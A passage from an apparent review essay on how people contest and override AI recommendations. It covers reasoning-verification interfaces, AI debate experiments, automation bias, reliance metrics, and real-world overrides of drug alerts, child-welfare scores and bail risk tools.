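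People may be unwilling to give each case four minutes. In a pilot with eight or ten applicants, participants stopped discussing disagreements after three or four and just dragged the sliders. A caseworker with 40 files a day would need over two and a half hours for these discussions, against 22 minutes with ordinary explanations. The researchers suggest keeping the discussions for difficult, high-stakes cases, which seems right, though something would first have to identify those cases.

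### Finding the faulty step

In the admissions experiment, nobody could say exactly which ratings were wrong, apart from the nationality bias. Researchers can measure how well people find faults more precisely by planting an error and asking them to locate it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 125 undergraduates this way in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, using step-by-step solutions to school arithmetic problems.

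Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The baseline was ordinary paragraphs of text. The other three formats were interactive. One showed the text one step at a time, one looked like lines of computer code, and one was a graph in which each quantity was a node and the links showed the calculations. All three also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

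Students correctly judged whether a solution was right 85.6 percent of the time with the graph, 82.5 percent with the code-like format, 80.6 percent with the step-by-step format, and 73.5 percent with plain text. Graph users were also slightly faster, at 58 seconds per problem against 65, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Nine of the ten solutions each student judged contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90 percent accuracy, better than any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to cover nine kinds of error without tiring the students. As a result, the overall score can't distinguish students who read carefully from those who were simply inclined to call solutions wrong. And because each student saw only one correct solution, the study gives little evidence of how often students objected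 to sound reasoning.

A better measure is whether students could identify the faulty step, which blanket suspicion does not help with. Here the gap was wider: 85.2 percent with the graph and 66.1 percent with plain text. (The paper prints an identical test statistic for accuracy, fault-finding and time, which is presumably a mistake in at least two of the three. Its separate comparisons of each format with plain text do support the first two findings.)

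Layout can make a false step easier to find. It is less clear that the graph itself caused the improvement, since the three interactive formats shared several features and did not differ significantly from one another. A bank that couldn't build an argument graph might get much of the benefit by colouring the key facts and showing them next to the reasoning.

Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check. An undergraduate can find a wrong step in a school calculation by redoing it, but a loan officer has no similar way to test the claim that a career break makes someone's income unreliable, which may be partly true. The students also did not have to notice a missing consideration from outside the problem, as a loan officer might with an applicant's reason for taking leave.

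Some tools try to help people check reasoning by marking suspicious steps. ReasonDiag, which Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe in *When the Chain Breaks*, divides a language model's reasoning into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web searches and translates logical steps into formulas for a program that tests whether the conclusion follows. The display marks failed steps in red, as well as their links to later steps that rely on them. In one trial, a mathematics student followed these links back from a wrong answer and found a subtraction in which the model failed to borrow from the thousands.

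The red marks are unreliable, however. On 13 pieces of reasoning containing 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught an average of 80 percent of the errors, but only 31 percent of the sentences it marked were wrong. Simply asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence caught fewer errors, 66 percent, but also raised fewer false alarms, as 43 percent of the sentences it marked were wrong. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because checking a marked sentence is easier than searching the whole text for an unmarked error.

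That is a reasonable tradeoff if people check the marks. If they accept the marks without checking, they will dispute about two sound steps for every faulty one. The evaluation does not show which happens. Sixteen people used ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but there was no comparison group, and the published results do not include how many false alarms participants recognised. Some also found the display hard to follow once many links crossed.

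### Correcting the reasoning and seeing the result

To contest a recommendation, users need a way to correct faults as well as find them. In the 2010s, Todd Kulesza and colleagues developed an early approach called explanatory debugging. Their prototype sorted messages into folders and showed the words that had led it to choose each folder. A user who saw that it was relying on an irrelevant word could remove the word or reduce its importance, and the system then re-sorted the other messages. In their experiment, people who could make these changes understood the system better and corrected its mistakes more efficiently than people who could only move messages to the right folder.

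As with the film recommender, each correction spreads to other cases but affects only the person who makes it.

Later researchers applied a similar idea to image recognition with *concept bottleneck models*. Such a model first estimates features that people can recognise, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the narrowing of a knee joint, and then uses only those estimates to produce its answer. If an expert corrects a wrong estimate, the model recalculates the answer. The stated features determine the output, at least to the extent that the model's estimates mean what their labels suggest. But the original tests simulated the expert by inserting correct values from the dataset, so, like the ArgEval test, they did not show whether a person would find the right feature to correct.

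*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a system that lets people edit a language model's written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 generates reasoning about the user's question, and GPT-4o rearranges it into a tree of topics. The user can add, rewrite or delete any part of the tree. Hippo also pauses when the reasoning relies on something only the user knows, such as a travel budget, and prompts the user for it. DeepSeek-R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

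Sixteen people tried Hippo and a simpler version that displayed the same kind of reasoning as editable text. They asked about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents whose memory was failing but who resented help. On seven-point scales, they rated themselves more in control with Hippo (5.75 against 4.19) and more aware of the assumptions in the reasoning (6.25 against 4.69). They were also more confident about their decision, but not significantly more satisfied with the answer.

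These dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure whether editing the reasoning led to better decisions. The ratings are a poor substitute because people can feel more confident without becoming more accurate. In the admissions experiment, for instance, people with ordinary explanations were more confident than people working alone but no more accurate. Seven of the sixteen said working through Hippo's reasoning made them less cautious about its final answer, and seven said it made them more cautious.

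People seldom edited anything, which may be the most useful finding. They answered questions when Hippo paused for them, but rarely changed the tree unprompted as it appeared. With the editable text, only four people added their own experiences or opinions. One said the reasoning "made a lot of sense, so I do not feel like changing anything". Another knew they could edit but didn't know where to start.

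Asking specific questions therefore seems to work better than offering an edit button. A bank might get better results by asking the officer "Was this career break parental leave?" than by inviting them to change any premise that looks wrong. An early version of Hippo, however, stopped at every point in the tree, which demanded too much attention, and one participant said that a model needing so many confirmations didn't seem very good. The questions also have to address the right premises. Hippo's questions came from uncertainties in the model's own reasoning, so a false premise presented with confidence might never prompt one.

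It is also uncertain how closely the answer follows the edited tree. DeepSeek-R1 writes its answer from text that includes the edits, so they can affect it. For example, after one participant mentioned that a friend tended to "gaslight", the answer advised what to do if that happened. But the model can still depart from the tree. When a user points to a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights related parts of the tree, which GPT-4o chooses by comparing the meanings of the two texts. The highlighting can therefore show that a premise and a conclusion are related in meaning, but it doesn't show that one produced the other.

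### When an opponent raises the objections

In all these systems, users must find the weak point in the reasoning themselves, though some systems offer hints. In a debate, an opponent looks for it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people reach the truth about scientific and technological developments they know little about.

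Each participant first chose between two statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it gave up on the idea after exploratory research. Some participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Others instead questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, true or false.

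Among the 92 people in the main debate group, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 who questioned a single advocate, it barely changed, going from 51.25 to 48.75 percent. The two groups differ more clearly in who changed their minds. The table includes answers from two further groups who read debates and then discussed them with others, recorded before the discussion.

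| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, all three groups | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Single AI advocate | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The single advocate changed many people's minds. But as with the imaginary bank chatbot, people who had been right were as likely to switch as people who had been wrong. Asking the advocate questions did not help them tell when it was defending a falsehood, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

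This result is a reason to worry about oversight that relies on people questioning an AI about its recommendation. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since a real system would argue for a false conclusion less often than an advocate assigned to either side. But oversight is supposed to catch wrong recommendations, and in this experiment conversation alone did not reveal them.

The debate result also deserves some caution, because the main group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, perhaps by bad luck, and part of its gain may have been a return to normal. All three debate groups together rose from 48 to 59 percent, a gain of 10 points compared with 16 for the main group, and neither of the two additional groups improved significantly on its own. About four in ten people still chose the false statement after a debate.

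Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy. In one set of participants, accuracy was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent afterwards. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned, by showing 89 participants a debate about one question and then asking them a different question on the same topic. They got 58 percent right, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

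An earlier paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from debate. Sixteen people answered difficult questions about short stories, each with two possible answers. They saw relevant extracts and had up to five minutes to consult the text. For some questions, they also read an argument for each answer and then a counter-argument to each, all by hired writers. They answered 72 percent correctly with these arguments and 75 percent without them, a difference that was not significant. The arguments also did not help when the researchers encouraged people to abstain unless they were fairly sure.

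The two experiments differ in many ways, including the quality of the debaters, but participants' access to other information may matter especially. Parrish and colleagues' participants could look at the story, while Carro and colleagues' participants knew little about the topics and had agreed not to look anything up, so the debate was their only source of information. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. If so, a loan officer with the complete file open might gain less from hearing both sides than an applicant who has never seen the file.

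Debate may also help people more than it helps language models. When language models acted as the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. A bank could not assume that showing a separate AI judge both sides of a debate would make it more reliable.

People in these debates never raised their own objections, so the experiments do not show that people can contest reasoning well. They suggest instead that a model could raise the objections and a person could judge them. Before a loan officer decides, a second model could attack each premise behind the recommendation and the first could reply. The officer would then judge the exchange and add facts that neither model has. The officer would not have to search for weak points, which most of Hippo's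 users did not try to do unprompted. But the second model would also object to sound recommendations, and in the debates about one in six people with the right answer gave it up after reading a case against it.

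## Experiments on overriding or adjusting whole recommendations

Disputing single arguments is worth the extra time only if people catch more errors that way than by following, changing or refusing the whole recommendation. Many experiments on these simpler choices, especially the older ones, measured how willing people were to use the system at all rather than how many errors they caught.

### Accepting too much and refusing too much

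*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants in simulated cases. Incorrect advice from a supposed AI affected their judgements.

*Algorithm aversion* is people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know is imperfect, even if it outperforms them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recall naming it in 2015 after finding that most participants were happy to rely on an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. Many then preferred human forecasts, even after watching the algorithm do better.

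By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People may therefore be attached to their own judgement rather than averse to algorithms in particular.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at West Point, the US military academy, on an aeroplane identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study counts these rejections as algorithm aversion, but some participants may have misidentified the aeroplane. Over-reliance and under-reliance are safer terms because they describe what people did without implying why.

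### Separating good judgement from caution

An officer who stops many wrong recommendations may be good at spotting errors, or may just refuse a lot. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose three officers each review 100 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones:

| Officer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
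| Trusting | 84 | 50 | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Wary | 50 | 16 | 1 | +0.5 | 67% |
| Perceptive | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 84% |

*Sensitivity*, written $d'$, measures how well an officer tells right recommendations from wrong ones. The *criterion*, $c$, measures how much convincing the officer needs before accepting one. If $H$ is the share of right recommendations accepted and $F$ the share of wrong ones, then

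$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $Z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. $Z$ is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent.

The trusting and wary officers are equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. But if the bank's AI were right nine times in ten, the trusting officer would make 81 percent of decisions correctly and the wary one only 53 percent. A bank that judged its officers by accuracy would prefer the trusting one, who accepts half of the AI's wrong recommendations.

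For the admissions experiment in the previous section, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 0.5 for people who used Deliberative AI and under 0.2 for people who saw ordinary explanations.

### A small power to adjust

The experiments that shaped this field used a simple statistical model that people could not argue with. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 288 people forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could stake their bonus on their own forecasts or on the model's, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Thirty-two percent chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

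A second study, with 816 people, tested how much control participants needed. When they could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47 percent chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, 71 percent did. With a limit of 2 percentiles, 68 percent still chose the model, although such a small adjustment can hardly correct a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles.

People who could adjust the model also made better forecasts in both studies, because more of them used it and it forecast better than they did. The third study shows this more clearly because it assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten forecasts instead of letting them choose. People who could adjust the model's forecasts freely were more satisfied than people who had to accept them, but significantly less accurate. People who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles were also more satisfied,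 and were about as accurate as the model alone.

Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 percent now left everything to it, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Having the power to intervene seems to have made people readier to give it up. (The second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had no feedback on how badly they would have done, which may explain part of the gap.)

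Replacing a forecast entirely is closer to an override. An earlier draft of the paper describes a test in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Letting people overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47 to 77 percent, but left accuracy about the same. In the student task, the same option improved accuracy.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the adjustment test with 280 people who forecast hourly bicycle rentals. When participants could change each forecast by up to 50 bikes, the share choosing the model rose from 51 to 74 percent, and the average error fell from 128 bikes to about 110.

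A rough calculation shows where that improvement came from. The model's own average error was about 80. If people who took its forecasts unchanged were off by that much, people who forecast alone must have been off by about 179 to produce the average of 128. With 74 percent using the model and nobody adjusting it, the average error would then have been

$$0.74 \times 80 + 0.26 \times 179 \approx 106$$

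The actual figure was slightly worse than this, so greater use of the model could explain the whole gain. The adjustments may even have done a little harm.

Bohlen and colleagues are more hopeful. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 could see its predictions, which suggests to them that people found and corrected its weaknesses. But most of the about 165 people who could both see and change the predictions did not beat the model. Small random changes to the predictions would also beat it in some runs of 20 forecasts.

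Half of the participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's forecasts. The graphs made no significant difference to how many participants chose the model or how accurate they were. This was a weak test of showing people the reasoning, though, because participants saw the graphs once, before the task, and never saw the reasons for a particular forecast.

The most worrying result comes from *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), in which 292 participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. They preferred the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and being able to monitor and adjust its recommendations raised this share by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and the decisions became less accurate overall.

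If a bank gave its officers a slider, acceptance and satisfaction could therefore rise even if the officers caught no more errors than before. The same could happen with an argument editor, so higher acceptance or satisfaction would not show that the bank's oversight had improved.

### A say in how the model works

Adjusting a forecast is a form of *outcome control*. *Process control* means influencing how the model is built, such as by choosing its training algorithm or inputs. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared the two in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced their aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not, and combining process and outcome control worked no better than either alone. They also repeated the earlier work on outcome control on two crowdsourcing platforms and only partly confirmed its findings.

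An earlier version, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, counts an appeal against a prediction as outcome control. By that definition, a loan applicant who disputes a refusal is asking for outcome control, while a manager who rewrites the career-break rule has process control.

These experiments, too, mainly measured whether people would use the system. If choosing the inputs doesn't make people more willing to use a model, that is no reason to deny them the choice, because someone may improve a model by removing a misleading factor and still sensibly distrust it.

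### Recommendations and the standard of evidence

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people want before they reach a conclusion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's output came from GPT-4 and was right 70 percent of the time. One group had no AI, and the other four had different designs:

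| Design | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The criterion here measures how readily people said a theme was present, whatever the AI had advised. All three designs with a recommendation made people say a theme was present on less evidence.

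Someone with the wary officer's figures, who finds 50 percent of the real themes and wrongly sees 16 percent of the absent ones, would find about 63 percent and wrongly see about 26 percent after a shift of −0.34. In the paper's opening example, where the task is matching suspects to evidence, such a shift would lead police to catch more guilty people but also accuse more innocent ones.

Adding an explanation did not prevent this shift, which was largest in the group that received one. Tools for exploring alternatives did not prevent it either when a recommendation was also on the screen. Most contestable systems show the recommendation together with its arguments, but it might be better to show the recommendation only after the officer has weighed the arguments.

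The evidence for that is not conclusive, because the plain recommendation and the evidence-only design differ by only 0.10, which could be chance given standard errors of 0.06. The 0.25 gap between the evidence-only design and the recommendation with an explanation is much less likely to be chance. Working through the evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

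People without AI seem to have been very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so lowering their standard of evidence could help where missing something would have serious consequences. But the interface changes the standard for users, who may not notice. Benk and Miller report that people with more knowledge of the task were just as susceptible, but all of the participants were lay people, so this is weak evidence about doctors or loan officers.

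### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which systems to trust. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with the language model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some students it was right about all of the first four questions, and for others it was wrong about all four. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

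The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer to that fifth question:

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, feedback after each question | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. Students in the second row rated the reliable assistant as wrong less often but followed the unreliable one just as much.

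Feedback helped a good deal, but it also had a drawback. In the third row, the assistant's last answer was always wrong, so the 67 percent had abandoned a right answer because of the assistant's good record. Students in that experiment had been 95 percent sure of their answers on average. Feedback had taught them how far to trust the assistant in general, which concerns the criterion, and this left them vulnerable when a usually reliable assistant made a mistake.

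Students had more trouble telling the assistant's true claims from its false ones. When they were unsure and had feedback, they adopted 82 percent of its false answers and 76 percent of its true ones, which was not a significant difference. They did better on the first question they discussed, which they had felt confident about. When the assistant disagreed with them on that question, they adopted 84 percent of its true answers and 57 percent of its false ones. People seem to need some knowledge of their own to recognise a bad argument.

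Conversation also made false answers more persuasive. In the experiment with confident students, 42 percent accepted the false answer after a discussion, compared with 17 percent after a one-line hint. The assistant was trying to persuade them, which a bank's assistant might not do. But a system that invites people to argue has more chances to persuade them.

Loan officers rarely get the kind of feedback these students got. A loan takes years to repay, and a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. Officers therefore learn least about wrongful refusals, the errors applicants most want to contest.

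### Thinking before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing functions* are design features meant to make people think harder about each recommendation, for example by asking for their decision before showing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported an influential early experiment in which these functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than explaining the AI's recommendations did.

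Less over-reliance is good news only if people don't also refuse more of the right recommendations, as the wary officer does.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. Cognitive forcing mainly benefited people with a high *need for cognition*, who enjoy effortful thinking. The same trait helped students resist the assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A bank could not count on cognitive forcing to help all its officers equally.

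People who decide before seeing a recommendation can still be swayed by it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one. In the admissions experiment, the people given ordinary explanations had also decided first, and they still followed most of the wrong recommendations.

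### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Trust ratings don't either, since people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

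Even the rate of over-reliance can mislead. If an officer would have refused an applicant anyway, following a wrong recommendation to refuse her counts as over-reliance, although the AI changed nothing. Ten of the studies therefore used a newer approach that looks only at cases where the person and the AI start out disagreeing:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to the AI's right answer.
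- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who started out right keeps that answer although the AI is wrong.

Suppose a loan officer and the AI initially disagree on 30 of 100 applications. The AI is right about 20 of these, and the officer switches to its answer in 15. The officer is right about the other 10 but holds firm in only 4. The officer's relative AI reliance is therefore 75 percent, and their relative self-reliance is 40 percent. A second officer switches in only 10 of the 20 cases but holds firm in 9 of the 10. Both officers decide 19 of the 30 cases correctly, so their accuracy is the same even though the second is much better at stopping the AI's errors.

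These measures require people to record a decision before they see the advice, which they did in 20 of the 22 studies. Recording a decision first makes people think, so the results may be better than they would be in an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Twenty of the 22 studies also relied on people without relevant expertise.

Both measures also leave out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong at the start. An officer who shares the bank's view of career breaks would refuse a parent for the same bad reason as the model, and would see nothing to override. An objection from the applicant might be the only way to correct that decision.

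## Records of professionals overriding deployed systems

Most participants in the experiments so far were volunteers working on invented cases. Hospitals, child welfare agencies and courts have used recommendation systems for years, and their records show what professionals do when overriding is part of the job. None of these systems lets users dispute individual arguments. Hospital drug alerts come closest, because many prompt a doctor who overrides them to give a reason.

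### Stated reasons for overriding drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record. It may warn that the drug interacts with another one, duplicates it, or resembles something the patient is allergic to. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, usually by picking a reason from a menu.

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. Reviewers in those studies judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate could mean careless doctors or useless alerts.

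Three audits looked closely at the reasons doctors gave for overriding the systems. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covered 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covered two hospitals in Riyadh, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covered a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama.

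| | Harvard practices | Riyadh | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of alert | Drug interactions | All medication alerts | Drug allergies |
| Share overridden | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Most common reason | "Will monitor as recommended" (44%) | "Physician approved override" (43%) | "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (43%) |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 68% of 496 | 79% of 307 | Not assessed |

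Slight and colleagues also read patients' charts to see whether doctors had done what they said they would. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but only 43 of these patients (36 percent) had the relevant test in time. Doctors who promised to adjust the dose followed through more often (21 of 35). In another 80 cases, the doctor chose "other" and left the text box empty, yet the chart contained a possible reason in 70 of them, so the stated reason was a poor guide to whether a good one existed.

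The 68 percent figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, who may have been less careful than their colleagues. It could be too high because the published counts imply that every override marked "other" or "patient has already tolerated combination" passed the first screening as appropriate. Only 214 of the 496 overrides, or 43 percent, were both appropriate and supported by the chart.

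In Riyadh, doctors selected no reason for 38 percent of drug alert overrides. Another 43 percent were marked "Physician approved override", which records only that a doctor made the decision. Doctors typed something in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Pharmacists still considered most of the sampled overrides appropriate. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 100 percent for alerts about switching a drug from injection to oral form to 43 percent for one kind of drug allergy alert. So the doctors did make dangerous mistakes, but the recorded reasons would not have helped anyone find them.

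Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they had learned to expect false alarms and would pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default. Requiring a reason can therefore just add a click, a mild form of ritual review.

One reason so many overrides are right is that an alert can be correct in content but not matter for the patient. At a hospital in Erlangen, Germany, pharmacists checked 647 medication alerts, most of which the software had rated severe (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*). They judged 535 correct in content, but only 105 mattered for the patient concerned. For example, candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium to dangerous levels, but the warning is of little use if the patient's potassium is normal. In Toulmin's terms, the warrant holds, but a rebuttal defeats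 it in this case. "Her potassium is normal" would be an ideal objection for a contestable system because it is specific and a program could check it against the laboratory results.

The same study also gives a reason not to review only what the software displays. The pharmacists made 244 interventions on ward rounds, and 158 of them were not prompted by an alert.

### Alerts that return after every override

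Even when an override was sound, it seldom affected later cases. In Alabama, 70 percent of the allergy alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received, and in 52 percent of all alerts, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. The 9,111 patients affected had an average of 11 alerts each. Doctors could mark an override "Allergy information not correct", which would at least identify the faulty premise, but they did so in only about 1 in 200 cases.

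Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52 to 70 percent of the alerts, presuming that patients who had received a drug before could tolerate it. They also acknowledge that doctors may override nearly everything out of habit. If so, an earlier override is weak evidence that the drug was safe, and a system that learned from overrides would also learn the habit.

*Why do users override alerts?* describes how researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a language model to summarise comments on eight alerts so that staff could improve the alerts. The researchers first had to remove blank comments, single characters and entries such as "ok" and "na".

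People may write more useful comments when an alert is rarer and concerns a judgement they care about. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about blood pressure in kidney patients. The alert appeared 1,243 times and users wrote 98 comments, far more per alert than in Riyadh. Some reported that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, which is the sort of fact the software needs. Others passed the responsibility to another physician.

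### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Auditors of drug alerts have to judge which overrides were right, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a more objective comparison. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or maltreatment to investigate. In August 2016 they began receiving a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the part of the score that predicts removal from home reached 18, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

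Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed some scores that were too high or too low, an error researchers could not ethically have introduced as an experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

Staff investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory. They were more likely to override a mark when it was mistaken, but they still investigated 57 percent of the cases marked by mistake.

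They did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Caseworkers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Staff likely did better with these cases partly because they needed approval to drop a marked case but not to investigate a low-scoring one. They would also fear missing a child in danger more than any other error.

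The staff had several advantages. They heard the original call, could still see the correct information in the county's records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The tool displayed no reasons or inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded staff to trust the summary and stop opening the records. An argument-by-argument design faces the same uncertainty. Someone who has just read about two earlier referrals can easily dispute the premise "no earlier referrals", but someone who hasn't read the records could easily accept it.

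Each override also corrected only one case. The faulty queries kept producing wrong scores for other families. A few written objections about missing referrals might have led the county to the fault sooner.

The study's "correct" score is only what the model would have calculated from the right data, and it may still have been wrong about the child. The results therefore show that staff could often compensate for bad data, which is easier than spotting a bad rule applied to good data.

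### How often judges depart from a risk score

Soon after an arrest, a US judge typically decides whether to release the defendant, require cash bail or order detention until trial. Many courts give judges a recommendation and a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

Three studies compare judges' decisions with these recommendations in detail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses records from a large mid-Atlantic city. The other two studies analyse randomised trials in which judges saw the recommendation in some cases but not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers one in four Utah counties. The table shows how often judges who saw a recommendation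 overrode it.

| | Recommendation to release | Stricter recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Dane County | 11% | 48% |
| Utah | 72% | 16% |

In the mid-Atlantic city, overrides were about equally common in each direction, because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention. The Dane County judge mainly overrode in the defendant's favour, while the Utah judges mainly overrode towards cash bail. Seeing the recommendation changed their decisions only a little. The Dane County judge's decisions differed from about 30 percent of recommendations when the judge had not seen them and about 25 percent when the judge had.

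### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because a court sees only what happens under the decision it made. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 of a judge's defendants. The judge releases 80 of them, and 8 miss court or are rearrested. The judge also releases 20 people the algorithm would have detained, and 4 of them miss court or are rearrested. The judge's failure rate is 12 out of 100, or 12 percent.

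The algorithm's failure rate depends on the 20 people it would have released but the judge detained. If none of them would have failed, the rate is 8 percent and the judge's overrides did harm. If all of them would have failed, the rate is 28 percent and the overrides did a lot of good. The true rate can't be determined from the records, however many there are. When Angelova and colleagues made no assumptions about detained defendants, they could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

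Comparing rearrest rates can mislead as well. In Utah, among cases where judges saw the score, 14.8 percent of people given cash bail against a release recommendation were later rearrested, compared with 11.8 percent of people released in line with the recommendation. This difference doesn't by itself show that the judges picked out riskier people, because cash bail may have prevented some arrests and contributed to others.

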